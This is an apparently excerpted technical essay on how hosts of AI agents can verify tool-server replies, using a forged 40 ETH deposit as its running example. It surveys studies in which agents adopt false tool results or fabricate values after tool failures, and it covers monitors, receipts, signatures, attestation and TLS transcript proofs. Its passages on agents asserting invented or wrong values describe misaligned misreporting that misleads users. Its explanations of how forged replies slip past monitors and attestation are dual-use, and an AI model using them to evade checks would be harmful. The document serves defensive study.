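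A single corrupted reply is a fair model of a passing fault, such as a stale cache entry or a bug that appears once. An attacker who controls the server can corrupt every reply, so the 0 out of 48 result applies to that case. The 133 synthetic tasks could not test checking against a different source, because every check used the same tables. A later section explains what makes a second source independent.

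### Worse off than with no tool

An agent that accepts a tool's false results might do better to ignore the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the same agent with a search tool that returned relevant text, misleading text or no evidence. With no evidence, the agent had to answer from memory.

One set of questions required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. F1 scores each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with relevant text, 22.3 with no text and 4.7 with misleading text. GPT-4o scored higher with relevant text (65.8) and with no text (52.7), but only 2.8 with misleading text. When the text was wrong but closer to the topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5. When only the first search returned misleading text and later ones returned genuine results, its score recovered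 to 39.1, which agrees with the ToxicBench results.

These are older models, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is still useful because it separates two harms of a bad tool. The agent loses the help a good tool would have given, and it abandons correct answers it would otherwise have given from memory.

Zhang and colleagues found that a warning about unreliable tools brought only modest gains. They also tested a filter that accepted a result only if repeated queries returned sufficiently similar text. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter caught nearly all the corrupted results, but scores improved only a little because the model then had to rely on its own answer, which was often wrong. A server that returns the same false result every time would pass such a filter. An agent checking the deposit has no answer in memory to fall back on, so if it distrusts its only source, it can only hold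 the goods.

### Broken tools and lying tools

Models handle a tool failure much better when the tool reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values from fictional company systems and made the tool return nothing usable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's reply could not support, or declined to answer for an invented reason. The rate of dishonest answers was 0.0% under a typical deployment prompt when the tool's reply carried an error status, and 45.3% when it carried the status "ok" and the value "[REDACTED]".

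Adding one sentence that required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for the retrieval before answering cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, the most encouraging result in this group of studies. The instruction works because these failures are visible in the reply. But a forged reply of "40 ETH, finalized" contains exactly the value that the agent requested, so a model that followed the instruction carefully would still write "OK".

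*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) reports a similar divide in tests with real files, databases and a local web server. When the system denied permission to read a file, four agents reported the failure or gave no result in 78.1% of runs. When the tool returned plausible but incomplete data, they stated a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. One agent read half the rows of a table and reported "total revenue across all rows" as 32,000, when the true total was 48,750. Telling the agents not to make up values lowered the rate of wrong assertions across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but did not help when data was incomplete (38% before, 40% after).

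Letting the models reason before acting reduced wrong assertions from 25.6% to 17.3%. Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, a stronger model combined with ordinary code, which checked whether the numbers in the answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. The monitor reduced wrong assertions to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% on incomplete data, because a total computed correctly from half the rows does follow from what the tool returned. A forged deposit would also pass this kind of check, because the agent would be reporting the tool's reply accurately.

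### How far these tests carry over to an attack

Researchers inserted all of these errors according to fixed rules and did not adjust them in response to the agent's behavior. An attacker who did adapt would keep the sign of a number, choose a value in the expected range, repeat it on every call and pick a subject the model knows nothing about. Yang and colleagues found higher adoption of plausible errors and of errors about recent facts, so their averages may well understate what a competent attacker could achieve.

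The tasks were also simpler than most real work. The numerical tables in ToxicBench have 4 to 12 rows, and Tao and Yin caution that they did not test production systems or naturally occurring errors. The agents usually had one tool, or several reading the same data. A deployed agent may have a second source, which could make it harder to fool if it consults that source. The same models also did far better when a false number came from a user than when it came from a tool, so the exact rates depend on details of the set-up and are not estimates of how often an attack would succeed.

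A model's doubts can still be useful if they trigger a check that the attacker does not control. In the Qwen runs, the model often had the correct number in its reasoning but reported the false one anyway, so the host's own code should decide whether to hold the goods. That code also can't rely on the model to flag a problem, because a forged deposit gives the model no reason to.

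## What signed tools, receipts and hardware attestation prove

Since the model cannot tell a forged deposit from a real one, a host may look for evidence about the server that sent it. Developers have proposed signing a tool's description, its code, a permit to use the server, a record of each call, and a report on the software a machine has loaded. In each case someone other than the server can hold the signing key, so the first premise of the two-world argument, that the attacker can use every key behind an honest reply, may no longer be true. The host must then determine whether the signed statement is relevant to the buyer's 40 ETH.

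| Evidence | Who signs | What the signature covers | What the host checks | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool definition | The tool's provider | Description, schemas, version, permissions | Signature, match with the approved version | What the program behind the description does |
| Release | The publisher | One exact version of the code | Signature under a key stored earlier | Whether the code is honest, and whether a remote server runs it |
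| Admission document | An authority the host's operator trusts | The server's identity and clearance | Signature, signer's authority, level, address | How an admitted server behaves |
| Receipt | A proxy next to the host | The call, its outcome, a hash of the reply | Signature, place in the log | Whether the reply is true |
| Attestation report | A key in the server's hardware | A hash of the loaded software, a nonce, a TLS key | Manufacturer's certificate, expected hash, nonce, TLS key | False input, later changes in memory, physical attacks |

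### Signed tool definitions

In plain MCP, the definitions that a server sends to describe its tools carry no signature, so anyone can copy the name and description of a well-known tool. Under *ETDI*, the provider writes a complete definition, with the input and output schemas, a version number and the permissions the tool needs, and signs all of it. Clients get the provider's public key separately, for instance with the host application or from a trusted registry. A client that receives a definition then does the following:

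1. It verifies the signature and rejects the tool if verification fails.
2. It looks up the version that the user approved earlier. If the version number is the same, it hashes the content and compares the result with the hash it stored. If they differ, it asks the user to approve the tool again.
3. If the version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version. If the number is lower, local policy decides whether to allow the tool, warn the user or block it.
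4. It stores the version, the hash and the permissions for next time.

A drop in a tool's version number needs a strict policy, because an old definition still has a valid signature. An intruder without the provider's key could restore a version that includes permission requests the provider has since removed.

If the provider keeps the private key off the server, an intruder there cannot change a tool's definition unnoticed, but may not need to change it. *ETDI* describes a "Daily Wallpaper" tool whose program on the server later changes to upload financial documents as well, while its name and version stay the same. To help detect such changes, the definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of its requests and responses, so that changing the contract requires a new version. But an intruder can make `check_deposit` report false deposits without changing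 its contract, because the tool still takes a transaction hash and returns an amount and a status.

### Signed releases

When a server runs on the user's own machine, the publisher can also sign its code. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* defines a release as one exact version of a package, including its manifest, code and dependencies. The publisher signs each release, and separate metadata names the current one. The host *pins* the publisher's key, which means it stores the key and accepts later releases only if their signatures verify with it. This stops an attacker who replaces a package on a download site, as the intruders did at Linux Mint.

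Signing a tool doesn't stop a dishonest publisher, or someone who slips bad code into an honest publisher's release. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a validly signed tool did its advertised job while passing confidential data to a destination that the security policy allowed. The signature check worked correctly because the publisher had signed that code, but a signature only identifies the publisher and doesn't show what the code will do.

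The paper's own remedy avoids relying on the tool's code to work as intended. It runs each call in disposable copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination may see. Tests detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences tested. That is a good result for confidentiality, but the paper does not address other kinds of harm. A tool confined this way could still falsely report to the seller that 40 ETH had arrived.

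Remote servers pose a more basic problem because the host never receives their code. A signed release in a public repository is not evidence that a remote server is running that release.

### Comparing a tool with its own past answers

A host can detect a changed program without seeing it by testing its behavior. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's responses to a bank of test requests, or probes, when the host first admits the tool. Before a later use, the host secretly selects some of these probes, sends them again, removes details that always vary (such as timestamps) and compares the new responses with the recorded ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the host refuses the tool. If there are several candidates for the recorded tool, the host picks the closest match, or none if two are about equally close.

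The number of probes depends on how differently a wrong tool behaves. Let γ be the gap between the right tool and the nearest wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the probes. With N candidates, one of them the right tool, the host will choose correctly with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it draws

m > (2/γ²) · ln(2N/δ)

independent random probes. For nine candidates and a 5% risk of error, a gap of 0.5 requires 48 probes and a gap of 0.1 requires 1,178. More impostors add little, because N appears inside a logarithm, but a small gap is expensive. For a server that lies only about the buyer's deposit, the gap is zero on any bank of probes that leaves that deposit out, and no number of probes is enough.

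Chen and colleagues observed this when they replaced ten tools with altered versions, eight of which differed from the original on at least some stored probes. With 32 random probes and a test for exact equality, the host wrongly accepted one of these eight replacements in 0.6% of checks. It accepted the other two every time, although they corrupted the answers to the agent's real requests. The method also needs an uncompromised tool when it records the first responses, and questions whose answers don't change. A question about an old Ethereum transaction would work, but the host cannot have a recorded answer for a payment the buyer claims to have made this morning.

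ProbeID is more useful for detecting that *something* has changed. Chen and colleagues tested 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks, keeping the version numbers fixed. Seven of the 59 tools changed their responses, three of them after a reinstallation of the same versions. These changes were not necessarily malicious, since a tool may query a service that has changed, but they show that a fixed version number does not guarantee fixed behavior.

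### Deciding which servers to admit

The current Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are hints about what a tool does, such as whether it only reads data. Clients should assume by default that a tool without annotations can change or destroy data and can reach outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to the same post, the first discussion of annotations raised the question of what value hints have if clients cannot trust them. Under the specification's rule, the problem becomes deciding which servers to trust.

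MCP does not settle this, as Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out. TLS shows that the host has reached the address it asked for, and OAuth, a common login standard, shows that the user may use the server. Neither shows that the host's owner has approved the server as a source of tools. Metere proposes a short document that names the server and its clearance, meaning the most sensitive data it may handle. An authority that the host's operator trusts signs the document on a separate machine, and the server publishes it at a fixed address. (The proposal calls such a server "attested" because someone has vouched for it. Hardware attestation is a different technique.)

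Before the first call, the host fetches the document and requires all of the following:

- The signature verifies under a key on the host's own list, which nothing can change while the host is running.
- That key has not expired, and the list permits it to vouch for the stated clearance.
- The clearance is high enough for the data the agent will send.
- If the document names permitted addresses, the server is at one of them.

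For each admitted server, the host also keeps a list of permitted tools and refuses calls to any other tool before sending anything over the network. In Metere's main example, an agent may search Gmail and write drafts but may not delete messages, even if Google's server advertises a tool for that.

Metere used a small language model to attack these checks. The model produced 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and 14,378 distinct forged documents, and the host rejected all of them. This is reassuring about the code but expected, since the host accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The developers learned more from a smaller set of hand-picked attacks, which revealed that an earlier version accepted a valid document from the wrong address.

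The admission check does not stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and Metere explicitly leaves that problem to other defences. The seller has to permit `check_deposit`, the tool an intruder would use to lie. Because the signing key is elsewhere, the intruder cannot raise the server's clearance, but can keep publishing the document the authority signed before the break-in. Metere lists expiry dates and revocation for individual documents as future work. Public MCP servers don't publish such documents yet, so for Google's servers a signed extension on the host's side takes their place.

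### Receipts from a separate proxy

The evidence so far concerns a server before it answers. A *receipt* concerns a single answer: it is a signed record that a host made a certain call and got a certain result. If the tool server signs the receipt, this is self-attestation again. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, gives the signing key to a proxy, a separate program that sits between the host and the server. For the seller's question, it would work like this:

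1. The host starts the proxy, and the proxy starts the tool server. Before doing so, it deletes the signing key from the settings that the server would inherit.
2. The host calls `check_deposit` with the buyer's transaction hash. The proxy passes the call on.
3. The compromised server returns "Deposit confirmed: 40 ETH, finalized". The proxy sorts the outcome into one of four classes: success, an error that the tool reported, a request the server rejected before running the tool, or a crash in the middle of the call. Here it records a success.
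4. The proxy writes a receipt with the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the reply, the outcome and the time, and signs it.
5. It adds the receipt to a log in the form of a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers them all. Changing an old receipt changes the root. The proxy also signs each entry together with the current root, so an attacker who edits the log and recomputes every hash still lacks valid signatures.
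6. Before the user sees the agent's final message, another component compares the message with the receipts. If the agent claims to have done something for which there is no receipt of a successful call, the component rejects the message.

The last step is the main purpose of the design. The previous section described agents that invented a value after a tool had failed. A receipt records the failure for the host, and the model cannot edit the receipt. In Maxwell's own tests, the verifier rejected all 200 receipts he had altered, and the proxy correctly classified 40 calls, ten for each outcome. The component that judges the agent's wording was less accurate. In 60 live exchanges, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also rejected 13 of 34 messages that the receipts supported.

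Every check passes for the forged deposit. Maxwell excludes malicious servers that report success while lying about their internal state, and writes that such a server's reply produces a "validly signed false receipt". The attacker lacks the proxy's key but doesn't need it, because the proxy signs a statement that the server returned certain words. That statement is true whether or not the buyer paid.

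This receipt is also less useful against the server's operator than a signature from the server itself. The seller controls the proxy, so the operator could argue that the seller made up the receipt. A seller who wants to recover the loss would do better to keep the server's signed reply too. The seller also needs the full text of the reply, because the receipt contains only its hash.

The key needs protection from the agent as well. If the proxy stores it in a file, an untrusted program under the same user account can read it, so Maxwell recommends a separate account or container. The log is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools, such as a command line. And the proxy speaks only to servers on the same machine, so a remote server needs a local bridge. (The software also groups copied web pages so that they count as one source, a problem to which a later section returns.)

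Some receipts record a decision about a call but not the reply. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft specification, defines a receipt that can show, for example, that a rule denied an agent access to a tool named `delete_database`. An auditor could use it to show which rules were in force, but it would not help the seller find out whether the buyer had paid.

### Signed results in the current protocol

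MCP has no built-in way to sign a tool's result. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no such feature among the changes in the July 28, 2026 version. Servers should now include their name and version in every result, but the server writes both itself. None of the 46 final or accepted proposals in Model Context Protocol's index has a title about signed results. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next version for March 30, 2027.

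Some proposals come closer to covering tool responses. One open question about Model Context Protocol annotations is whether to extend them from tools to the responses that tools return, and a draft on "trust and sensitivity annotations" is under discussion. But if the server fills in these annotations, an attacker who compromises it will control them too.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a layer around MCP that signs every message and tool definition and protects against replays. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF and which has no standing as a standard. The scheme would let a host detect changes a gateway makes in transit, but not false messages from an intruder who can use the server's key.

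### Remote attestation, step by step

None of these methods establishes which program a remote server is running. *Remote attestation* can do so using the server's hardware. *Bootstrapping Trust in Modern Computers*, by Parno, McCune and Perrig, describes the task as capturing a computer's state securely and communicating it to someone elsewhere, such as a user who wants to know whether a web server will protect her data.

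Current processors for data centers can set aside a *protected environment*, a region of memory that they encrypt and isolate from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The details vary between manufacturers, but an exchange with a tool server in such an environment goes roughly as follows:

1. **Measurement.** As the program loads, the hardware hashes it. This hash is the *measurement*. A program that differs by one byte gets a different one.
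2. **Nonce.** The host sends a fresh random number.
3. **Key binding.** The program generates a new TLS key pair inside the protected environment. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and asks the hardware to include the result in a report.
4. **Report.** The hardware signs the measurement, this hash and details such as the firmware version with its *attestation key*. A certificate from the manufacturer links that key to a genuine processor.
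5. **Verification.** The host checks the certificate against the manufacturer's root key, which it already holds, and checks that the manufacturer has not revoked it. It compares the measurement with the value it expects. It then recomputes the hash from its own nonce and the TLS key that the server offers. If everything matches, it sends its question over a connection that uses this key.

The host therefore has two trust anchors, the manufacturer's root key and the expected measurement. The expected measurement has to come from someone who has read the program's source code, compiled it and obtained the same hash. If the host takes the value from the server's own website, it is in the same position as the Linux Mint users who compared the altered file with the altered checksum.

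With good anchors, attestation can expose a replaced server program, which a server's ordinary signature cannot do. Suppose an intruder uses a stolen access token to replace the program, which Li and Gao showed to be possible for some MCP servers. The new program has a different measurement, so the host refuses to connect. Even an administrator with full control of the operating system cannot read the TLS key or swap the program without detection. The attacker therefore cannot use the key that a genuine reply requires, as long as the hardware protects its secrets and the program has no exploitable flaws.

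### False input and later changes

An attested program will pass on forged records from a compromised RPC provider, as any other honest tool server would. The attestation report is accurate even though the answer is false, because the report describes the program.

Attestation does help with the connection to the provider. The program can check the provider's TLS certificate inside the protected environment, so the operating system, which carries the traffic, cannot alter the provider's reply. But the provider could still send false records. To detect that, the program would have to check the records against evidence from the blockchain, which a later section explains. The host could often run the same check itself, without trusting the server's hardware.

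The hardware takes the launch measurement when the program loads, so the measurement stays the same if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running program and changes its instructions in memory. The host can send a new nonce and get a new report, but the report will contain the old measurement. The measurement also omits scripts and settings that the program loads after launch, unless the program adds them. The attack on LayerZero in April 2026, which a later section covers, included an in-memory change to RPC nodes.

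Restarting the program removes a change that exists only in memory, but not the flaw that let the attacker in, so the attacker may be able to return the same way. A small program with few features is safer because it has fewer flaws and a reviewer can realistically read all of it before approving its measurement.

### Which machine signed the report

A valid report shows that a genuine processor measured the approved program, but not necessarily that this processor is in the machine the host means to check. Parno (2008), in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*, described this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many ordinary computers. A user wants to know whether her computer is clean. Malware on it forwards her questions to a real TPM in the attacker's computer, instead of her own, and passes the answers back. Parno called this a cuckoo attack. His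 formal model suggested several solutions, but he concluded that no practical version of them was fully satisfying.

A compromised tool server could forward the host's nonce to a second machine that runs the approved program, and return that machine's report as its own. If the report covers only the measurement and the nonce, the host will accept it and continue exchanging data with the compromised server. Binding the TLS key to the report prevents this, because the private key exists only inside the second machine's protected environment. The compromised server can relay the encrypted traffic but cannot read or change it, so the seller gets an answer from the approved program.

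So for a remote service, a relayed report with a bound key may do no harm, because the seller cares more about which program answers than about where the machine is. But the host still doesn't know who owns the machine that signed the report, and attacks from 2025 made this more important.

In October 2025, academic researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use inexpensive equipment placed between a server's processor and its memory to observe encrypted traffic. Both attacks require physical access to the server, and in some cases they recovered the secret attestation key. Anyone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurement and any TLS key. A host would see a valid certificate, the expected measurement and its own nonce, even though the other side could be running any program in ordinary memory. The first premise of the two-world argument would then hold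 again.

An attacker could extract a key from their own machine, without entering the honest operator's data center, and use it if the host accepts reports from any genuine processor of that type. The manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but the attacker has no reason to disclose it. Intel and AMD responded that their protections are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind.

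How far to trust an attestation report therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. If a large cloud company owns the machine, and the host can confirm with that company that the processor belongs to it, an attacker needs physical access to the company's premises or help from its staff. If an unknown operator runs the tool server on hardware in a spare room, the person who might want to deceive the seller can also open the machine. In that case, the seller should not release goods worth 40 ETH based on the attestation report alone.

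## Signatures and transcripts from the source of the data

A signature by the source gives the seller evidence about the data itself, whereas an attestation report or a proxy's receipt gives evidence about the tool server. An attacker who controls the tool server cannot forge the signature without the source's key. How much the signature protects the seller depends on what the source signs and what the host checks.

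No single party keeps the record of an Ethereum deposit, so no one can sign a reply on its behalf. The next section covers proofs from the chain. Here, suppose the buyer has agreed to pay the €100,000 for invoice 5071 by bank transfer instead, and the seller's bank signs its replies.

### A signed reply from a bank

1. When the seller sets up the agent, the host stores the bank's public key. (A later section explains how to deliver such keys safely.)
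2. The host draws a nonce as a request identifier. It asks the tool server whether the seller's account has received payment for invoice 5071.
3. The tool server forwards the question and the identifier to the bank.
4. The bank looks in its ledger and writes a statement with four fields: the value (€100,000 credited), the subject (the account and the invoice), the time, and the request identifier. It signs all four together.
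5. The tool server forwards the statement and the signature to the host.
6. The host verifies the signature with the stored key. It compares the subject and the identifier with its own question, and checks that the time is at most two minutes ago. Only then does it read the value.

Now suppose the buyer has not paid and an attacker controls the tool server. The bank's true statement shows €0. If the attacker changes this to €100,000, the signature no longer matches. The attacker can sign a new statement with another key, but the host verifies it with the bank's stored key and rejects it.

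The attacker may instead replay a genuine statement from September, when the buyer did pay but then had the transfer reversed. That statement contains the identifier of an earlier request, so the host rejects it. If the bank did not sign an identifier, the host could check only the statement's time, and the attacker could reuse any statement less than two minutes old.

The attacker can also get a fresh signature on the answer to a different question. If another customer has paid €100,000 for invoice 5070, the tool server can ask the bank about that invoice and attach the host's nonce. The bank returns a true statement with a valid signature, the right nonce, the current time and the right amount, but for the wrong invoice. A host that checked the signature and the nonce but not the invoice would release the goods.

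The attacker can still withhold the bank's answer, which only delays the sale. Omission is more dangerous when the answer is a list of separately signed ledger entries, because the server can forward a ten o'clock credit and leave out its reversal at eleven. The bank can prevent this by signing either the complete list of entries up to a stated time or the balance at that time. The host should treat an unsigned "no payment found" as a missing answer, since anyone could have written it.

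### The Update Framework

The bank's signing key is on a machine that answers requests, so an intruder in that machine can use it. Software publishers can protect their keys better, because a program does not change after its release and a person can sign it on a machine that is not connected to the download server. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification whose developers began work in 2009, applies this idea to a whole distribution system. It assumes that an attacker can answer the client's requests, for example from a compromised download server, and it divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

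- **Root** keys sign the list of keys that belong to each role. A client starts with a trusted copy of this list, which comes with its software.
- **Targets** keys sign the names, sizes and hashes of the files that clients may install.
- **Snapshot** keys sign the version numbers of all the current targets lists.
- **Timestamp** keys sign the hash of the latest snapshot, often and with a short expiry time.

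Under The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions*, only the snapshot and timestamp keys may be online, where a server can use them automatically. The others stay offline, for instance on a separate machine. After a break-in, the attacker's options depend on whether the online keys are also lost:

| The attacker tries to | With the download server only | With the snapshot and timestamp keys too |
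| --- | --- | --- |
| Serve an altered file | Fails, because its hash is not in the signed list | Fails for the same reason |
| Serve an old version with a known flaw | Fails once the old timestamp has expired | Fails for clients that remember a newer version, but can deceive new clients until the old list expires |
| Hide the existence of updates | Works until the timestamp expires | Works until one of the files signed offline expires |
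| Combine lists from different dates | Fails, because no signed snapshot matches | Possible, if no version number is lower than one the client remembers |

An attacker can always block updates, but expiry dates make the omission visible. Once the timestamp expires, the client reports a problem instead of treating the lack of updates as normal. The Update Framework's *Security* states the rule that trust should expire unless someone renews it.

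A role can also require several signatures. If the root role requires three of five keys, a thief with two cannot change anything. To replace the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the new list. A client that has been switched off for years can therefore follow the changes step by step from the keys it started with. An attacker who obtains enough root keys can authorize any software, and according to The Update Framework's specification, safe recovery from that is nearly impossible.

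Offline keys are only partly practical for the Python Package Index (PyPI), which distributes Python software, because developers expect their uploads to be available at once. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) therefore proposes that PyPI sign new files automatically with an online key. Offline keys would sign only a fixed division of the files into 16,384 groups, and the proposal recommends destroying those keys after a single use. The scheme protects users against a malicious mirror, which has no signing key. An intruder in PyPI could still sign malicious files until PyPI's administrators revoked the online key or the offline signatures expired, after about a year. *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), a draft extension, proposes that developers sign their packages as well.

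Offline keys are poorly suited to live values such as a bank balance or an exchange rate. The source does not know the value until someone asks, and the signed reply must include an identifier that the host has just generated. The signature therefore cannot be prepared in advance, and fetching a key from a safe for every request is impractical. Offline keys work for records that rarely change, such as a diploma, a company's list of official payment addresses or last Friday's closing price. For live values, the holder of an offline key can authorize an online key for one day at a time. This limits how long a stolen online key is useful, but an intruder who is still inside the source can sign anything the source can.

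### Codecov, 2021

A hash published in a second place can expose an attack without signatures or transcripts, if someone compares it. Codecov is a company that measures how much of a program's code its tests cover. Its customers' automated build systems downloaded and ran a script called the Bash Uploader to send in their results.

According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker found a storage key in one of the company's public Docker images (packaged copies of its software) and used it to change the script that customers downloaded from Google Cloud Storage. A single changed line sent the build system's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. As at Linux Mint, HTTPS could not have exposed the change.

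Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports that the altered script was online during 108 periods between January 31 and April 1, 2021. On April 1, a customer computed the SHA-256 hash of the downloaded script and found that it differed from the hash on GitHub, a separate site where Codecov published its code. The attacker's key gave access to the storage but not to the GitHub repository. At Linux Mint, by contrast, the intruders could edit both the links and the checksums, which were in the same database.

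The check exposed the attacker's change, but only after two months. Codecov later admitted that its documentation had not made the check visible enough and that some of its own integrations with other companies' services did not run it. The change was present only intermittently, so a customer who checked a single download could have received a clean copy, which would not have shown whether the next one was clean. In the meantime, the attacker could collect credentials from everyone who did not check. CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, emphasized replacing those credentials.

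*Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) provides a few lines of code that automate the comparison. The code reads the version number from the downloaded script and fetches the hash for that version from GitHub. This catches an altered script, but an attacker could serve a genuine old version with a known flaw, and the check would pass because GitHub still lists its hash. The Update Framework prevents this kind of rollback by having clients remember version numbers.

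### Signed replies over HTTP

A bank that answers questions on request needs an online key and an agreed format that shows the host exactly what the signature covers. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) defines such a format for web requests and replies. The signer chooses parts of the message and writes each on its own line with its value. It then adds a final line, which can contain the signing time, an expiry time, a nonce and the name of the key, and signs the whole text. The verifier rebuilds this text from the message it received and checks the signature against it.

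A flag named `req` marks parts that come from the request, so a signed reply can cover the question as well as the answer. In one of the standard's examples, the signature covers the reply's status and content hash, and the request's method, host name, path and content hash. It leaves out the query (the part of a web address after the question mark) because the query does not matter in that application. If a bank copied this example but took the invoice number in the query and did not repeat it in the reply, an attacker could ask about invoice 5070 and present the answer as one about invoice 5071.

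The signature covers a header field containing the hash of the message body, not the body itself, so the verifier must also hash the body and compare the two. A verifier that skips this step will accept a false body under a genuine signature. According to the IETF standard, an attacker can also add or change any part of the message that the signature does not cover. The host's code should discard those parts, including any summary from the tool server, before the model reads the result.

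Even specialists found it hard to bind a reply to its request. In an earlier draft of RFC 9421, the reply's signature covered the request's signature rather than the request's contents. In February 2023, a contributor to an IETF mailing list reported that this made practical attacks possible (IETF, 2023). The final standard recommends against this because a signature over another signature does not cover the parts that the inner one covers. Heenan's *Issue with http sig request/response binding* reported the same flaw in FAPI 2, a security profile for financial services. Justin Richer, a co-author of RFC 9421, suggested that the reply's signature cover all the required parts of the request instead.

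When a tool server sits between the host and the bank, the bank signs its answer to a request that the tool server sent and the host has never seen. To verify the signature, the host needs the parts of that request that the signature covers, as well as the bank's original headers and body. It must also check that the request was for the right information. Many tool servers return only a short text that they have written from the source's data, and the host can't verify the signature against that text. Their developers would have to change them to pass the originals along.

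Developers cannot assume that a data service signs its replies. RFC 9421 defines how to sign but does not require it, and an ordinary reply from an Ethereum RPC provider contains a result or an error and no signature. FAPI 2 specifies how banks can sign their replies, but its existence does not show how many banks follow it. A developer can test a service by sending the `Accept-Signature` header, which requests a signature and can include a fresh nonce. If the reply is unsigned, the host needs other evidence of what the source sent.

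### Proving what a source sent over TLS

Even if a source doesn't sign its data, TLS authenticates its replies to whoever connects to it. For public data, the host can bypass the tool server and open its own HTTPS connection to the source. This is simple, so it is worth considering before anything more elaborate. This approach doesn't work when only the tool server has the password or API key that the source requires.

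The tool server cannot pass the protection of TLS on to the host. Both ends of a TLS connection authenticate data with the same secret keys, so a recording of the session proves nothing to a third party, as with the message authentication codes in the first section.

TLS transcript proofs, which also go by the names *web proofs* and *zkTLS*, remove this limitation by keeping part of the key from the client. TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a protocol from researchers at Cornell University, both add a second party, here called the notary. The details differ, but the bank example would run roughly as follows:

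1. The tool server and the notary carry out the TLS handshake with the bank together. Each ends up with a share of the session keys, and neither has a complete key. The bank sees an ordinary client and does not have to change anything.
2. They encrypt the request in a joint computation that does not reveal the tool server's password to the notary.
3. The bank sends its encrypted reply. The tool server commits to it, for example by giving the notary a hash, before it has everything it would need to forge a different reply.
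4. The two complete the computation, and the tool server can now read the reply. The notary signs the commitment and the time.
5. The tool server sends the host the notary's signed statement and the relevant parts of the conversation, with the password hidden. The host verifies the notary's signature with a key it already holds. It then checks that the certificate belongs to the bank, that the disclosed text matches the commitment, and that the request concerned invoice 5071.

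The method assumes that the tool server and the notary do not collude. If the same attacker controls both, the attacker can combine the two key shares and forge a reply from the bank. A notary run by the tool server's operator therefore adds almost no protection. In DECO, the party that wants to be convinced can act as the notary. A host that did this would not have to trust an outside notary, but it would have to take part live in every session, and the result would not convince anyone who distrusts the host.

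Joint computation is slow, so some later designs reduce it by placing the notary on the network path. The notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, and the tool server later proves what the copy contains. These designs also assume that the attacker cannot interfere with the connection between the notary and the source.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) applied transcript proofs to AI agents. They were concerned that a dishonest operator running an agent for other people might alter its inputs or outputs, but the same proofs work against a compromised tool server. In tests on realistic calls to language models and other services, the overhead was typically less than three times that of a direct call. They conclude that such proofs appear to be the most practical choice when a call contains a secret. For public data such as price feeds, they often consider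 it enough to fetch the data through a proxy in a protected environment, which adds less overhead but depends on the hardware, as the previous section described. Their demonstration trading agent, VeriTrade, uses both methods.

An overhead of this size is acceptable for a €100,000 invoice but probably not for every step of a busy agent. Grigor and colleagues reduce the overhead per message by sending several messages through one session, which needs only one handshake. An agent that looks up a single balance cannot do this and may have a higher overhead than their average. The technique is also still new in this field. ElizaOS, a widely used toolkit for building agents on blockchains, has only an experimental adapter for it.

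As with a signed reply, the host must check that a transcript proof's subject matches its question and reject old transcripts, because a transcript made before a reversal is still genuine afterwards. The tool server can also withhold results selectively. If an exchange rate fluctuates, a dishonest server can request it 20 times in two minutes, obtain 20 valid proofs and present the one that suits the attacker. Grigor and colleagues do not claim to prevent such selection. The host can make it harder by accepting only a transcript that contains a new identifier supplied by the host, from a notary that refuses to use any identifier twice.

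### When the source is compromised

None of these methods protects against a false entry at the source. If an intruder adds a €100,000 payment to the bank's ledger, the bank's signature on it will be valid, and a transcript proof will correctly show that the bank reported the payment. Grigor and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the external services an agent uses behave as specified. The signature thresholds in The Update Framework help only if the key holders examine what they sign. If five developers approve whatever the build machine produces, an intruder in that machine can get five valid signatures on a program with a backdoor.

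An honest source can also be wrong. A clerk may credit the wrong account, and the bank will sign that balance like any other. For some facts, the host can check with a second party who learned of them independently. For example, it can ask both the carrier and the recipient whether a parcel arrived. The seller has fewer options because the bank's own ledger is the main record of whether the money has arrived. If the seller ships the goods and the bank reverses the mistaken credit a week later, the seller is left without the goods or the money, even though the signature was valid.

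## Checking an RPC provider with state proofs

Thousands of nodes hold a copy of Ethereum's accounts, and every block header contains a 32-byte hash, the *state root*, that depends on every balance on the chain. A client that has the right state root can use a state proof to check a balance from any RPC provider, even one an attacker controls.

### A tree of four accounts

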